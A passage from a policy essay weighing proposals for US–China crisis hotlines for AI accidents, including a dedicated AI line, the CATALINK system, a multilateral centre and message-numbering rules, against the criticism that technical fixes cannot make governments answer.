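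Karson and Koh write that Washington's calls to Beijing on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the collision near Hainan in 2001. The second case is doubtful, since another account says that President Bush's aides decided against using the hotline. Karson and Koh also report that calls on the defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice, which would make it nearly useless for an AI accident even if Beijing wanted to talk.

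Karson and Koh expect China to treat an AI line differently because both governments fear the same accidents. American officials became more worried after Anthropic gave only limited access to its Mythos model, and Chinese specialists were also concerned. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If Beijing expects to need the line itself, it has less reason to demand concessions for using it. Karson and Koh also prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first.

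This argument is plausible, but a civilian official can be ordered not to answer, just as a military officer can. The AI dialogue also appears to have missed its first public deadline, even in a year of friendly summits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine messages between technicians would be a better sign of that habit than another announcement.

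CATALINK would do little to change a leader's mind. The institute says states would use it as they saw fit. Its main advantage here may be that a leader can read a text privately without being seen to take a call. An agreed duty to confirm receipt would help on any line, because states could easily meet it. A multilateral centre might make silence somewhat more embarrassing, since several governments would notice if one stopped responding.

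### Too many lines

If an American AI agent broke into the ground station of a Chinese satellite, Beijing could complain over the leaders' hotline, the defence link, the cyber line or the space line, and an AI line would add a fifth option. The American offices that answered might not know about each other's messages, and their hurried explanations could easily differ. Taylor and Bean cite a historian who says there are now "many 'hotlines'" because leaders also have their own mobile phones.

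The institute calls CATALINK "additive", meaning it would supplement the existing lines. This addresses the fear of losing a working hotline, but not the fear of confusion. In *The CATALINK Brief*, the institute itself complains that governments have no authoritative definition of a hotline and may treat informal channels as equivalent. Karson and Koh defend a separate AI line, arguing that the people who answer the other lines could not judge the technical details. Their argument is reasonable, but an expert could also join an existing line.

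Simple rules could remove much of the confusion. Governments could number each message and use the same number on every line that carried it. They could also agree that the leaders' written text prevails if messages conflict. A backup such as CATALINK would then be useful, as long as everyone knew when to use it. Operators would still have to test it regularly, and people could be as frightened if it went silent as they would be if the hotline did.

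### The technical-fix criticism

Taylor and Bean address their criticism to CATALINK's developers, among others. They argue that hotline designers think of communication as information moving between two points, and of failure as noise or a broken link. On this view, a better device produces better communication. But a government that ignores a call is also communicating, and no device can repair that. They also warn that a hotline may mainly make leaders appear to have a crisis under control.

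The institute replies that CATALINK would also be "a catalyst for dialogue and collaboration", because governments would take part in confidence-building measures and learn to use the system together. This has some merit, since officials who met to exchange keys would at least learn who their counterparts are. But under the institute's plan, these steps begin only after states have expressed interest, and gaining that interest is the hardest political step.

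The criticism applies less to the other proposals. Hotline rules and a centre are both political agreements from the start. Karson and Koh chose the AI line's hosts, scope and voluntary form with politics in mind, though they may expect too much from a template.

Taylor and Bean's argument also has a limit, because equipment sometimes fails when both sides do want to talk. Putin could not reach Bush on 11 September 2001, and on 10 May 2025 Pakistan at first could not connect its hotline to India to arrange a ceasefire.
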